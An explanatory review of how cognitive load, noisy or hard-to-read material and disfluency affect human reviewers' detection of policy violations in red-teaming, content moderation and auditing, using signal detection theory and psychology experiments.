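# Cognitive Load and Human Reviewers' Detection of Policy Violations

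## The review task and how detection is measured

Policy review means examining an item, such as a post, recording, chat log or invoice, and deciding whether it breaks a written rule. Social media platforms, AI developers and auditors pay people to do it. Reviewers must first work out what the item says or shows, then compare that with the rule. If the first step takes a lot of effort, they may have less attention left for the comparison and miss violations they would have caught in a cleaner copy. Psychologists have studied parts of this problem for decades, but few researchers have run experiments on professional reviewers, so much of the evidence comes from other people doing other tasks.

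A reviewer might receive a nine-second voice message, recorded beside a busy road, that another user has reported as a threat. The platform bans threats of violence but allows obvious jokes and song lyrics. The reviewer first decodes the clip by working out what words are in it. Then she has to understand them. "I'll be waiting for you after work" could be a threat or the offer of a lift, depending on who is talking to whom. Next, she checks the decoded content against the policy to decide whether the rule requires a named target and whether the exception for jokes applies. Finally, she records a verdict.

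A reviewer who makes a mistake at the first step, decoding, can apply the policy perfectly and still leave a threat online, for example by hearing "I'll hurt him" as "I heard him." Expectations can also affect decoding. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011), Helen Fraser, Bruce Stevenson and Tony Marks played people a disputed stretch of a poor recording from a real murder case and gradually revealed the evidence. Fraser says there were 190 participants, from a wide range of demographic groups. The Conversation later reported that almost nobody heard the words in the inaccurate police transcript until the experimenters suggested them, and then a third of the listeners confidently did. The listeners had no policy to apply, so the result concerns only decoding, but a moderator who opens a clip labeled "possible threat" is in a somewhat similar position.

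### Three settings

Red-team review follows an adversarial test in which a tester tries to provoke an AI system into breaking a rule. A reviewer then judges whether the system's answers or actions broke it. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google in which 227 testers held 8,360 written conversations with a language model, each aimed at one rule of a content safety policy. The conversations averaged about 16 turns. Two reviewers rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and wrote down their reasons. When their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then added another rating. If the system can also act, for instance by running code or sending emails, the reviewer reads a trace, which is the record of the system's steps, tool calls and stated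 reasons.

Content moderation applies the same kind of judgement to what people post. In *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks*, Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues (2020) describe the usual process, drawing on their experience at Facebook. Users report posts, and software scans uploads. The software may remove a post immediately if it rates a violation as very likely. Other potential violations go to a large pool of trained, paid reviewers, and a post is removed if several of them agree. The rules have exceptions (a bloody body is probably prohibited, but a birth scene may be allowed), and some depend on the poster's intent, which Halevy and colleagues consider very hard to determine even for people. Posters also misspell words, sometimes deliberately to confuse the detection systems. The European Commission reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half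 of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms and conditions.

Auditors inspect a sample of items to draw conclusions about the whole population, because inspecting every item would cost too much. One use of a sample is to estimate the rate of deviations from a prescribed control, such as payments that lack evidence of the required approval. The American standard for audit sampling is *AS 2315*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. *AS 2315* distinguishes the risk of an unrepresentative sample from "nonsampling risk", which includes an auditor's failure to recognize a misstatement in a document he has examined. A larger sample reduces only the first risk. Halevy and colleagues note that platforms also typically use a sample to measure prevalence, the share of items that are true violations.

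### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on a person's limited working memory and attention at a given moment. Working memory briefly holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. Cognitive load theory came from 1980s research on teaching. As *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies* (2026) restates it, people can process only a few new, interacting elements at a time, and instruction that demands more impairs learning.

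Cognitive load theory separates intrinsic load, the difficulty of the task itself, from extraneous load, which does not contribute to the task. *The Application of Cognitive Load Theory to the Design of Health and Behavior Change Programs* (2025) attributes extraneous load to poor teaching technique or poor presentation of information. Some versions of the theory add a third type, germane load, for the effort of building up knowledge. For a reviewer, deciding whether a sarcastic remark counts as a threat under a rule with four exceptions imposes intrinsic load, while traffic noise over the remark adds extraneous load. The two loads add up, so noise could in principle impair a judgement that has nothing to do with hearing. Expertise reduces intrinsic load, while better design can remove extraneous load directly.

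The line is less clear in review than in a classroom. A moderator can't rewrite a post the way a teacher can rewrite a bad handout, and if the poster garbled the text to get past a filter, the garbling is arguably part of what the moderator has to judge. Difficult items can be degraded or hard to parse. Degraded material has an impaired signal, such as a blurred image, noisy audio, or garbled text. Hard-to-parse material has an intact signal but takes effort to understand, such as a post that mixes languages or a very long machine log. Noise makes review harder for nearly everyone, while a dialect makes it harder only for reviewers who don't speak it.

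Another question is whether cognitive load theory, which was originally about learning, transfers to a reviewer's job of detection. *Transforming clinical reasoning* (2026) applies the theory to diagnosis, where intrinsic load is a doctor's work of weighing several hypotheses at once and extraneous load is the effort of filtering out irrelevant patient history. Like review, diagnosis requires professional judgement under load, but a doctor does not compare an item with a written rule. In red teaming, Weidinger and colleagues treat the load on human raters as a practical limit on how many parameters they could add to their instructions.

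Tiredness, boredom and distress can also lower detection, but in different ways from cognitive load. A tired reviewer may miss a threat in a perfectly clear recording, a reviewer may get bored when the task demands too little, and a distressed reviewer may look away from an image she can see clearly. A rough way to tell load from tiredness is to follow a noisy item with a clean one. The extra load should disappear with the noise, while tiredness stays. In practice these effects mix, because overloaded people become confused, frustrated and less motivated. The usual measures of detection don't show which of them lowered it. For example, *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* (2026) used high-contrast, easily identified stimuli but measured responses with the same two indices as studies of difficult material.

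### Detection rate and false-flag rate

A reviewer can miss a violation or flag an acceptable item, so measuring her performance takes at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of true violations that she flags, and the miss rate is one minus this. The false-flag rate is the share of acceptable items that she flags. The detection rate means little on its own, because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

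Measuring both rates requires knowing the correct verdicts. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness at Facebook, uses the judgement of an expert in the written policy as ground truth for a subset of posts. Managers can also add seeded items, whose correct verdicts they already know, to the queue. Without known verdicts, differences between reviewers are hard to interpret. In the Google exercise, reviewers who belonged to the demographic group under attack judged that the model had broken the rules on hate speech and stereotypes in 45% of cases, against 30% for reviewers from outside the group. Reviewers from the group may have detected more violations, needed less evidence to report one, or both, and we can't tell which from the two percentages.

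Figures that companies publish often measure something other than detection. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* (2026), TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were later confirmed as accurate. That percentage measures how often software, rather than human reviewers, was right when it acted. It could be the same whether TikTok caught nearly all violations or only a tenth of them.

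### Discriminability and criterion

Signal detection theory converts the two rates into two more useful quantities. Psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s and applied it early on to military radar. It assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence in the reviewer's mind. Violations produce more on average, but the amounts vary, so the bell curves for violations and acceptable items overlap. The reviewer flags any item whose evidence exceeds a cut-off. This is a model of behaviour, so moderators aren't expected to be able to state their cut-off as a number. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose the theory as a framework for people who look for errors in AI outputs. They add that anyone measuring how well people detect unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

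Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. It captures how well the reviewer tells violations from acceptable items, whatever her readiness to flag. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means that she wants more evidence and flags less. With equal spread in both curves, the formulas are:

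d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-flag rate)

c = −½ [z(detection rate) + z(false-flag rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. At exactly 0% or 100% the result is infinite, which is a problem when a careful reviewer makes no false flags. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* (2025), a study of perception, uses a standard correction for zero false-alarm rates, which in effect adds half a case to each count.

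Suppose a reviewer hears 1,000 clips, of which 100 contain threats. On clear recordings, she detects 80% of the threats and wrongly flags 10% of the clips without threats. On noisy recordings, her detection rate falls to 60%. Interpreting this drop requires knowing how often she wrongly flags clips on noisy recordings too.

| Recordings | Detection rate | False-flag rate | d′ | c | Threats missed (of 100) | Wrong flags (of 900) |
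|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 20 | 90 |
| Noisy, false flags unchanged | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 40 | 90 |
| Noisy, false flags down | 60% | about 3% | 2.12 | 0.81 | 40 | about 28 |

If false flags stay at 10%, d′ drops from 2.12 to 1.53, which means the reviewer has become worse at telling threats from other talk. c also rises, which can be misleading because her cut-off hasn't moved relative to the acceptable clips (10% of them still exceed it). The curve for threats has moved towards the cut-off, which shifts the midpoint from which c is measured. If false flags instead fall to about 3%, d′ is unchanged, so she tells threats apart as well as before but needs more evidence before she flags one.

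Overall accuracy does not show this. It is 89% on the clear clips and 87% when d′ falls. When only the criterion moves, accuracy rises to 93%, even though reviewers miss twice as many threats as they do on the clear clips.

The remedy depends on whether d′ or only the criterion has changed. If d′ has fallen, the reviewer needs better evidence or more skill in using it, such as cleaner audio or a colleague who knows the dialect. Telling her to be stricter would bring detection back to 80%, but it would also raise the false-flag rate to about 24%, or some 220 wrong flags where there used to be 90. If only the criterion has moved, an instruction about what to do in doubtful cases may be enough. *Fairness On The Ground* cites psychological evidence that people shift their thresholds when they have an incentive to.

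Whether they should shift them depends on how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is four times as bad as a false flag, the same paper's arithmetic implies flagging every item with more than a 20% chance of being a violation. Difficult material also doesn't necessarily make people flag less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that longer traces make an overseer more inclined to reject correct work, without necessarily reducing d′. The overseers in that study are language models, so it is at most suggestive about people.

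Neither index alone can establish why reviewers make errors. *Perceptual Bias in Motion Discrimination* (2025), a study of people judging which way something moved, points out that a change in c can come from perception rather than a decision to be cautious. For example, road noise that masked the harshest sounds in every clip would make both threats and harmless talk sound less threatening. The reviewer would flag fewer clips, so c would rise while d′ might hardly change, and the right remedy would be to clean the audio. *Fairness On The Ground* notes that a low d′ can mean either that the judgement is inherently hard or that reviewers are making avoidable mistakes, for instance because they don't care much about errors and rush.

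Adding a few hundred obviously harmless items, such as birthday greetings, to the queue will lower any reviewer's false-flag rate, so a comparison between clear and noisy material is fair only if the underlying judgements are equally hard. d′ also combines all four steps of review into a single measure. Mishearing a threat produces the same miss as hearing it correctly but forgetting the rule. To tell these errors apart, a researcher has to ask reviewers what they heard as well as what they decided.

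## How decoding effort takes attention from checking

A reviewer can write down every word of a noisy clip correctly and still miss the threat in it. Psychologists call one possible explanation the effortfulness hypothesis. The effort of identifying a degraded message, even correctly, may use up mental capacity that people would otherwise have for remembering, understanding or judging it.

The hypothesis only concerns messages that people decode successfully. If a reviewer mishears a threat, the noise caused the mistake directly, and we don't need a theory of attention to explain it. To test the hypothesis, we therefore have to find a drop in performance that mishearing can't explain.

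### Memory for speech in noise

Rabbitt (1968), in *Channel-Capacity, Intelligibility and Immediate Memory*, tested people's recall of lists of spoken digits. When noise covered the later digits in a list, people recalled fewer of the earlier ones, which they had heard without noise. The noise couldn't have masked digits they had already heard, so it presumably interfered with storing or rehearsing them.

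Researchers cited this experiment almost 500 times before anyone directly replicated it. Guang, Lefkowitz and colleagues (2021) did so in *Recall of Speech is Impaired by Subsequent Masking Noise*, with a large online sample, and got the same result with both the original statistical analysis and a more powerful modern one.

Rabbitt also reported the effect for whole passages of speech, but that finding has replicated less well. Brown, Sewell and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy speech impairs retention of previously heard information*, tried to replicate it at three noise levels. At one level, people remembered the first half of a passage better when the second half was noisy, the opposite of Rabbitt's finding. At the other two, noise made no difference. Brown and colleagues also reanalysed data from the digit replication and found that noise only impaired memory for what came immediately before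 it. A passing lorry might therefore make a reviewer forget the phrase she has just heard, but there is little reason to think it would make her forget what she heard two minutes earlier.

McCoy, Tun and colleagues (2005), in *Hearing loss and perceptual effort*, compared older adults who had good hearing with others whose mild-to-moderate hearing loss degraded the signal. The groups were similar in age, education and verbal ability. Participants heard a running series of words and had to recall the last three whenever it stopped. Both groups recalled the final word almost perfectly, so McCoy and colleagues inferred that they had identified all three words. The group with hearing loss still recalled fewer of the two earlier words. As Van Engen, Chandrasekaran and Smiljanic (2012) note in *Effects of Speech Clarity on Recognition Memory for Spoken Sentences*, this happened when the words were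 hard to predict from those before them. Predictable words are presumably easier to identify, so they use less capacity.

Researchers cannot assign people to have hearing loss, so the two groups may have differed in some other way that affects memory. Marsh, Ljung and colleagues (2015), in *Failing to get the gist of what's being said*, avoided this problem by testing the same people with and without noise. They analysed data from 26 Swedish adults who listened to lists of 36 words. Each list covered three themes, such as sleep. In a pilot study, the noise reduced correct identification of words by only 4.5%. In the main experiment, it reduced recall by 16%, from 10.45 words per list to 8.78. Noise also made listeners less likely to group the words by theme when recalling them. This last finding is the most relevant to reviewers, because noticing how words relate is closer to judging a message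 than repeating the words is.

Some evidence suggests that hard-to-parse speech has a similar effect. In *Speech intelligibility and recall of first and second language words* (2015), listeners recalled 46.1% of words in Swedish, their first language, and 42.3% in English, their second. Extra noise lowered recall by about the same amount, from 46.6% to 41.8%. Part of the language difference could be because listeners didn't recognise some English words.

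Clear speech can also help when there is no noise. Van Engen and colleagues played sentences to 33 young adults in a quiet room, and the listeners were much better at recognising the sentences later if the speaker had pronounced them carefully. But the careful versions lasted about twice as long, so the listeners may have benefited from the extra time rather than the lower effort.

### Capacity and motivation

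Most of these researchers assume that people have limited mental capacity and can choose how to use it. Pichora-Fuller, Kramer and colleagues (2016), in *Hearing impairment and cognitive energy*, built the Framework for Understanding Effortful Listening (FUEL) on this assumption after a workshop of hearing researchers. They define effort as deliberately allocating mental resources to overcome obstacles to a goal. FUEL is based mainly on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 1973 theory that capacity varies with arousal and that people divide it among activities according to their habits, their intentions and the demands of the task.

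Pichora-Fuller and colleagues give more weight to motivation. Their example is a guest at a noisy party who listens hard to an interesting story and then stops trying when the conversation turns dull, even though the room is as loud as before. She stops because she has decided that listening is no longer worth the effort, not because she has run out of capacity. A moderator could do the same with a muffled clip she expects to be harmless.

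FUEL is hard to refute because motivation can explain almost any result. If noise lowers detection, the reviewer may have run short of capacity or not cared enough to use it, and if noise has no effect, she may have tried harder. Pichora-Fuller and colleagues call FUEL a framework rather than a model because it doesn't yet make quantitative predictions, and they say researchers haven't agreed on a scale for effort, demand or motivation.

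### Judging sentences in noise

Memory experiments don't test the most important step in review, comparing a message with something else and giving a verdict. Robertson, Lansford and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing it in *Intentional encoding does not alter the trade-off between speech-in-noise perception and memory*. They asked 49 young adults at Utah State University to judge 72 spoken sentences true or false as quickly and accurately as possible. The sentences, such as "ice melts in warm weather" or the same sentence with "cold" in place of "warm", required only general knowledge.

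Each person heard 24 sentences at each of three signal-to-noise ratios: −2, −4 and −6 decibels. The noise is stronger than the speech at all three, and at −6 it has about four times the speech's power. The experimenters warned roughly half the listeners that a memory test would follow and asked them to memorise the sentences as they judged them. The others knew only that there would be a second task. Everyone then read 144 sentences, half of them new, and said which ones they had heard.

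| Measure | Not forewarned → forewarned | −2 dB → −6 dB |
|---|---|---|
| d′ for true-false judgements | 1.11 → 0.89 | about 1.5 → 0.5 |
| Response time | 1.31 s → 1.72 s | 1.49 s → 1.55 s |
| d′ for later recognition | 0.58 → 0.74 (uncertain) | fell |

The d′ values of 1.5 and 0.5 are the average d′ plus the noise effects from the study's statistical model. An unbiased listener with these values would be correct about 78% and 59% of the time. Forewarning had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a drop from about 71% to 67% correct. The two groups did not differ detectably in c, so forewarning seems to have made listeners worse at telling true sentences from false ones, rather than more inclined to give one of the answers.

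Forewarning didn't clearly improve memory either. The forewarned group scored higher on the recognition test, but the difference is statistically consistent with no benefit. Robertson and colleagues suggest that judging whether a sentence is true already makes people process its meaning deeply, so trying to memorise it adds little.

The analysis of the recognition test counted only those of the 72 earlier sentences that the listener had judged correctly, and people still recognised fewer of the ones they had heard in heavier noise. This is uncertain support for the effortfulness hypothesis, because a listener who understood nothing would judge half the sentences correctly by guessing. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis may have included a small number of sentences that listeners hadn't fully understood, but the number was probably not small, since accuracy was about 59%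 in the heaviest noise. The results of McCoy and Marsh are better evidence, because their listeners identified nearly all the words.

### Whether there is one pool of capacity

Robertson and colleagues expected noise and forewarning to worsen each other's effects, as they should if both draw on the same limited capacity. Suppose a listener has 10 units of capacity and needs 4 to judge a sentence (the numbers are invented). Noise takes another 4, and so does memorising. She can cope with either one alone, because the total is 8, but both together bring it to 12 and her judgement suffers.

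The experiment showed no such compounding. Forewarning lowered d′ and slowed responses by similar amounts at every noise level. The effects were additive, so a listener with both burdens lost about the sum of the two separate losses. Robertson and colleagues suggest that noise may limit perception while memorising draws on something else, so that the two don't share a single bottleneck, but they say their study can't settle the question.

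There are good reasons to agree with them on that. In the invented example, the burdens compound because they cross the limit of 10. A listener already past the limit might lose the same amount of accuracy for every further unit, in which case the effects of two burdens on a single pool would add up. The experiment had no quiet condition, so its listeners may have been past their limit from the start. Its sample was also so small that it could have missed a modest interaction.

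If the effects of noise and a complicated rule simply add together, simplifying the rule helps about as much on clear clips as on noisy ones. If each makes the other worse, simplifying the rule helps most on noisy clips, and a platform should send those clips to the reviewers with the fewest other things to keep in mind.

An experiment by Shen, Fitzgerald and Kulick (2022), in *Interactions between acoustic challenges and processing depth in speech perception*, suggests that the demands of noise and of the task compound. Young adults either repeated a sentence or judged whether the speaker sounded tired, while the researchers measured how far their pupils widened, as a sign of effort. One group listened in noise and another in quiet. Noise widened the pupils more when people repeated the words than when they only judged the voice.

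Whether this contradicts Robertson depends on what pupil size measures, and researchers disagree about whether bodily signals track effort. Kahneman considered pupil dilation the best single index of effort. But in *Effects of Noise and Serial Position on Free Recall of Spoken Words* (2021), background chatter that made listening more effortful produced smaller peak dilations and wider pupils beforehand. In *Autonomic Nervous System Responses During Perception of Masked Speech*, Francis, MacPherson and colleagues (2016) measured sweating and pulse in 14 people who listened to speech in noise, speech under other voices and a computer-generated voice. The three conditions were about equally difficult, judging by listeners' accuracy and ratings, but the noise and the other voices produced stronger bodily reactions than the computer voice. Possibly people find noise annoying, and the annoyance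 affects sweating and pulse even when understanding the words takes no extra thought.

According to *Measures of Listening Effort Are Multidimensional* (2019), each measure gives consistent results when repeated, but the measures correlate only weakly with one another, so they probably capture different things. A platform therefore couldn't tell from tracking its moderators' pupils how much attention the moderators had left for the policy. Testing whether they detect violations in seeded items would be more direct.

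### Limits that effort can and cannot lift

Trying harder helps with some difficult items and not with others. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow drew this distinction in *On Data-Limited and Resource-Limited Processes* (1975). Performance is resource-limited when more attention would improve it, and data-limited when, as Shen and colleagues describe it, only the quality of the available data determines the result, so extra effort is useless or impossible. The same task can move from one state to the other. A reviewer who concentrates on a muffled clip will make out more words until she has extracted everything the recording contains.

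If a car horn has completely covered a name, concentrating harder won't help the reviewer. She needs another copy of the recording or some other evidence. If she made out the name but forgot to check whether the rule exempts song lyrics, a second listen, more time or a reminder could prevent the miss. How much people can make out in the same recording varies somewhat, because practice with degraded speech improves their ability to understand it.

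Robertson's results fit this distinction fairly well. Heavier noise greatly reduced accuracy but slowed people by only 0.06 seconds, as if thinking longer would have helped little. Forewarning reduced accuracy much less but slowed people by 0.41 seconds, as one would expect if they were dividing their attention between two tasks. Robertson and colleagues don't interpret the figures this way, and a slower response could have other causes.

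Moderately noisy clips may take more attention from checking than the noisiest ones. Peelle's (2014) review of brain-imaging research, *Methodological challenges and solutions in auditory functional magnetic resonance imaging*, describes an experiment in which frontal areas of the brain were more active for moderately distorted speech than for clear or unintelligible speech. People apparently work hardest when they have a reasonable chance of understanding. Most reviewers will recognise when a recording is too poor to understand however hard they try, so they can mark it as unclear and move on. A half-intelligible recording may be riskier, because the reviewer works out the words and has no obvious sign that she skipped part of the check.

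### Accepting statements under load

A reviewer who doesn't finish checking an item still has to give a verdict. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people believe a statement as soon as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a second, more effortful step. Load should therefore make people accept statements they would otherwise reject.

Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (1990). They showed students supposed translations of Hopi words, such as "a monishna is a star", and then told them whether each was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted the students and they had to press a button. The interruptions led them to later remember more false statements as true, but not more true statements as false. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone gave students crime reports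 with the false statements in red type. Students who had to search for digits while reading recommended longer prison terms when the false statements made the crime look worse. These students had read the statements and knew what red type meant, so their errors look more like failures of checking than of decoding.

Later experiments have narrowed the claim. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov found in *Believe It or Not* (2005) that load had this effect only for statements that tell people little when false. Tobias Richter, Sascha Schroeder and Britta Wöhrmann reported in *You Don't Have to Believe Everything You Read* (2009) that people could reject false statements under load if they had relevant background knowledge. Marion Vorms and colleagues repeated the Hopi experiment in *Plausibility Matters* (2022), with some translations more plausible than others. People seemed to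 treat the implausible statements as false from the start, and the bias towards "true" did not hold for them, which makes the default much weaker than the one Gilbert proposed.

Robertson's listeners also had to reject false sentences. The forewarned group, which had the extra task of memorising the sentences, was not detectably more inclined to answer "true". This is only weak evidence against Gilbert, because intending to memorise a sentence is a mild load and listeners already knew, for example, that ice doesn't melt in cold weather.

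Even if Gilbert were right, load could lead reviewers either to miss violations or to flag harmless clips, depending on which statement they accept. A reviewer under load might believe a speaker who says "I'm only joking" and miss a threat, or believe the queue's "possible threat" label and flag a joke.

### From decoding to detection

For a reviewer to detect a violation by applying the policy, she has to decode the item, check it against the right rule and recognise that it breaks the rule. This gives a simple formula:

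detection rate = P(decoded) × P(checked, if decoded) × P(recognised, if checked)

Each factor after the first covers only the items that got through the previous step. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Case | Decoded | Checked, if decoded | Recognised, if checked | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear items | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Degraded items | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
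| Degraded items, if only decoding worsened | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The degraded material lowers detection from 77% to 50%, but worse decoding alone would have lowered it only to 73%. Most of the loss comes from violations that the reviewer decoded but didn't check. A manager who tested her only on transcripts would find 90% of them correct and might conclude that the noise hardly mattered.

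The formula leaves out lucky catches. A reviewer who can't make out a clip may flag it to be safe, which would raise her detection rate and probably her false-flag rate. The formula also doesn't show that effort lowers the middle number. Some psychologists have argued that a hard-to-read font makes people check text more carefully, in which case the middle number would rise.

The speech experiments don't provide real values for that middle number. Rabbitt, McCoy and Marsh measured memory, and a moderator who forgets a phrase can usually replay it, though this takes time. Robertson's task does involve a comparison and a verdict, but with facts that people have known since childhood. A written policy with four exceptions is much harder to keep in mind, so noise might impair checking more than it did in the laboratory. But a moderator who has applied the same rule for three years may hardly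 need to think about it. The listeners were mostly students, other young adults or older people with hearing loss, and none was applying a policy. To measure the middle number, a researcher would have to give working moderators clear and noisy versions of the same violations, keep only the clips they transcribe correctly, and ask which rule they considered for each one.

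## Whether difficult text makes readers more careful

Some psychologists expect difficult text to make readers check more carefully. They think a reader who struggles with a text takes this as a sign that her first impression may be wrong, so she looks again. They call the feeling that something is hard to process "disfluency", and most of their experiments create it with a faint or ornate font.

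Difficult text could plausibly make reviewers more careful, because they can easily miss a violation in an item that looks routine. Suppose an auditor knows that a certain manager isn't allowed to approve payments. She sees that manager's signature in the approval box of a payment form and passes it without comparing the name with the rule. If the signature were smudged, she would have to work out whose it was, and she might then notice the problem. The effortfulness hypothesis predicts the opposite, because working out the name would leave her less attention for the rule.

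### The Moses illusion

The Moses illusion, which Erickson and Mattson first reported in 1981, is a well-known laboratory version of the auditor's mistake. When psychologists ask "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even though they know that the man in the story was Noah.

Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, describe the leading explanation, Park and Reder's two-pass account. The reader first matches the question quickly against what she knows. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so the match is good enough and she answers. She makes a second, careful pass only if the match is poor, and can then notice the wrong name. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon instead of Moses.

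Trying harder doesn't help much. In *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) gave 98 students 40 trivia questions, half of them distorted in this way. They warned the students that some questions might be unanswerable and offered "can't say" as an option for every question. The students chose "can't say" for 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the undistorted ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. Some of the misses were probably due to ignorance, since a similar group of students knew only 70% of the relevant facts. But when Speckmann and Unkelbach paid for correct answers in later experiments, the illusion shrank only slightly, so disfluency would have to do more than motivate readers to be accurate if it is to help.

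Song and Schwarz thought difficult text might make readers more careful, because text that is hard to read seems less familiar, and people may then trust their first answer less. They asked students an undistorted question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, banks and pocket knives, and then a distorted one. Half of the students read both questions in black Arial and the rest in grey Brush Script, which imitates handwriting. The distorted question in the first experiment, which had 32 students, was the Moses question. The second experiment had 60 students and asked what swallowed Joshua in the Bible (it was Jonah who was swallowed).

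| Question and answer | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Moses: "two" (mistaken) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Moses: "can't say" (correct) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Cuckoo clocks, first experiment: "Switzerland" (correct) | 15 of 17 (88%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Joshua: "whale" or "fish" (mistaken) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Joshua: "can't say" (correct) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
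| Cuckoo clocks, second experiment: "Switzerland" (correct) | 19 of 30 (63%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The hard font reduced mistaken answers in both experiments, but it also made students less likely to say "Switzerland", the correct answer to an ordinary question. In the second experiment, that drop and the rise in "can't say" answers were small enough to be due to chance. Song and Schwarz argue that if the font had only made students pay more attention, they wouldn't have done worse on the ordinary question. They conclude that the students relied less on the first answer that came to mind, which helps when that answer is wrong and hurts when it is right.

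The samples are very small, and each student answered only one distorted question. Song and Schwarz report a p-value below 0.02 for the drop in "two" answers, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small groups, gives about 0.05.

Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) ran the only large replication, reported in *Disfluent Fonts Don’t Help People Solve Math Problems*. They asked 539 people waiting for fireworks in Boston the Moses question, and 69% answered "two" when it was in a normal font, compared with 66% when it was in a hard-to-read one, a difference well within chance. But unlike Song and Schwarz, they didn't warn people that some questions might be malformed. Policy reviewers always know that some items break the rules, so Song and Schwarz's version is closer to their situation.

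That version has only weak support. In *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment, including the warning, with 52 people online as a university course project. In the easy font, 92% answered "two", compared with 69% in the hard font. They didn't report the answers to the cuckoo-clock question, so we can't tell whether people reading the hard font were better at spotting the distortion or just more reluctant to give the obvious answer.

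### Better judgement or more hesitation

Signal detection theory can help separate these two explanations, but the answer depends on what counts as a flag. If any response other than the obvious answer counts, students in the first experiment flagged the Moses question and the cuckoo-clock question at the same rate, 12% in the easy font and 47% in the hard one. This makes d′ zero in both fonts, while c falls from 1.19 to 0.08. On this count, the hard font made students much more likely to reject the obvious answer but no better at telling a bad question from a good one.

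The hard-to-read font looks more helpful if only "can't say" answers count as detection. Detection in the first experiment then rises from 6% to 40%, with no false flags, since nobody gave that answer to the cuckoo-clock question in either font. But the cuckoo-clock question doesn't look like a trick, so a fairer test would also ask some people how many animals Noah took, in both fonts, and count how many wrongly objected.

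A reviewer has similar options, since she can usually flag an item, pass it or escalate it to a senior colleague. Hesitation moves her away from whichever verdict seems obvious. If most of the queue is harmless, the obvious verdict is to pass, so hesitation will make her flag or escalate more items and probably catch more violations. If software has already labelled every item "possible threat", the obvious verdict may be to flag, and hesitation could lead her to pass real threats. Song and Schwarz cite evidence that disfluency makes people put off decisions, which suggests that she would escalate many of the doubtful items.

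Escalation can be an inefficient way to find violations. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 posts are violations, and a reviewer reading easy copies passes 20 of them along with 900 acceptable posts. If difficulty makes her escalate a tenth of the posts she would have passed, her colleague has to read 92 more posts to find two violations. If she flags those posts instead, her detection rate rises from 60% to 64%, but her false-flag rate rises from about 5% to 15%. Her d′ falls from 1.87 to 1.41 because the extra flags are no better than random picks from the posts she would have passed. Hesitation is useful only if it is greater for violations than for acceptable posts.

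### Reasoning problems in hard fonts

*Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) contains the most famous evidence that disfluency makes people think. Forty Princeton students took the Cognitive Reflection Test, three maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say 10. Students who read the problems in a small, faint, italic font solved 2.45 of them on average, against 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font.

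Meyer and colleagues pooled this experiment with 16 attempts to replicate it, totaling 7,367 people. Participants averaged 1.43 correct answers in a normal font and 1.42 in a hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the hard-to-read font's effect runs from 0.06 fewer correct answers to 0.05 more, so even a small benefit is unlikely. Only the original experiment found a statistically significant improvement.

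They also explain the original result convincingly. All the improvement came from one problem, about machines making widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and 4 of 20 in the normal one. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The students with the normal font were probably just unusually bad at that problem, which made the hard font look helpful.

Alter and Oppenheimer replied that the hard font might help only people who can solve the problems once they think about them. This objection is reasonable, because a prompt to think more can't help someone who is unable to find a better answer. Meyer and colleagues tested it by telling some participants afterwards that the tempting answers were wrong and letting them try again. Among the 2,145 people who then solved all three problems, first-attempt scores averaged 2.46 in the normal font and 2.45 in the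 hard one.

The hard font slowed people down from a typical 50 seconds to 53 in the four experiments that measured time. They may have spent the extra three seconds just reading. So a manager who saw reviewers spend longer on blurred items couldn't conclude that they were checking more carefully.

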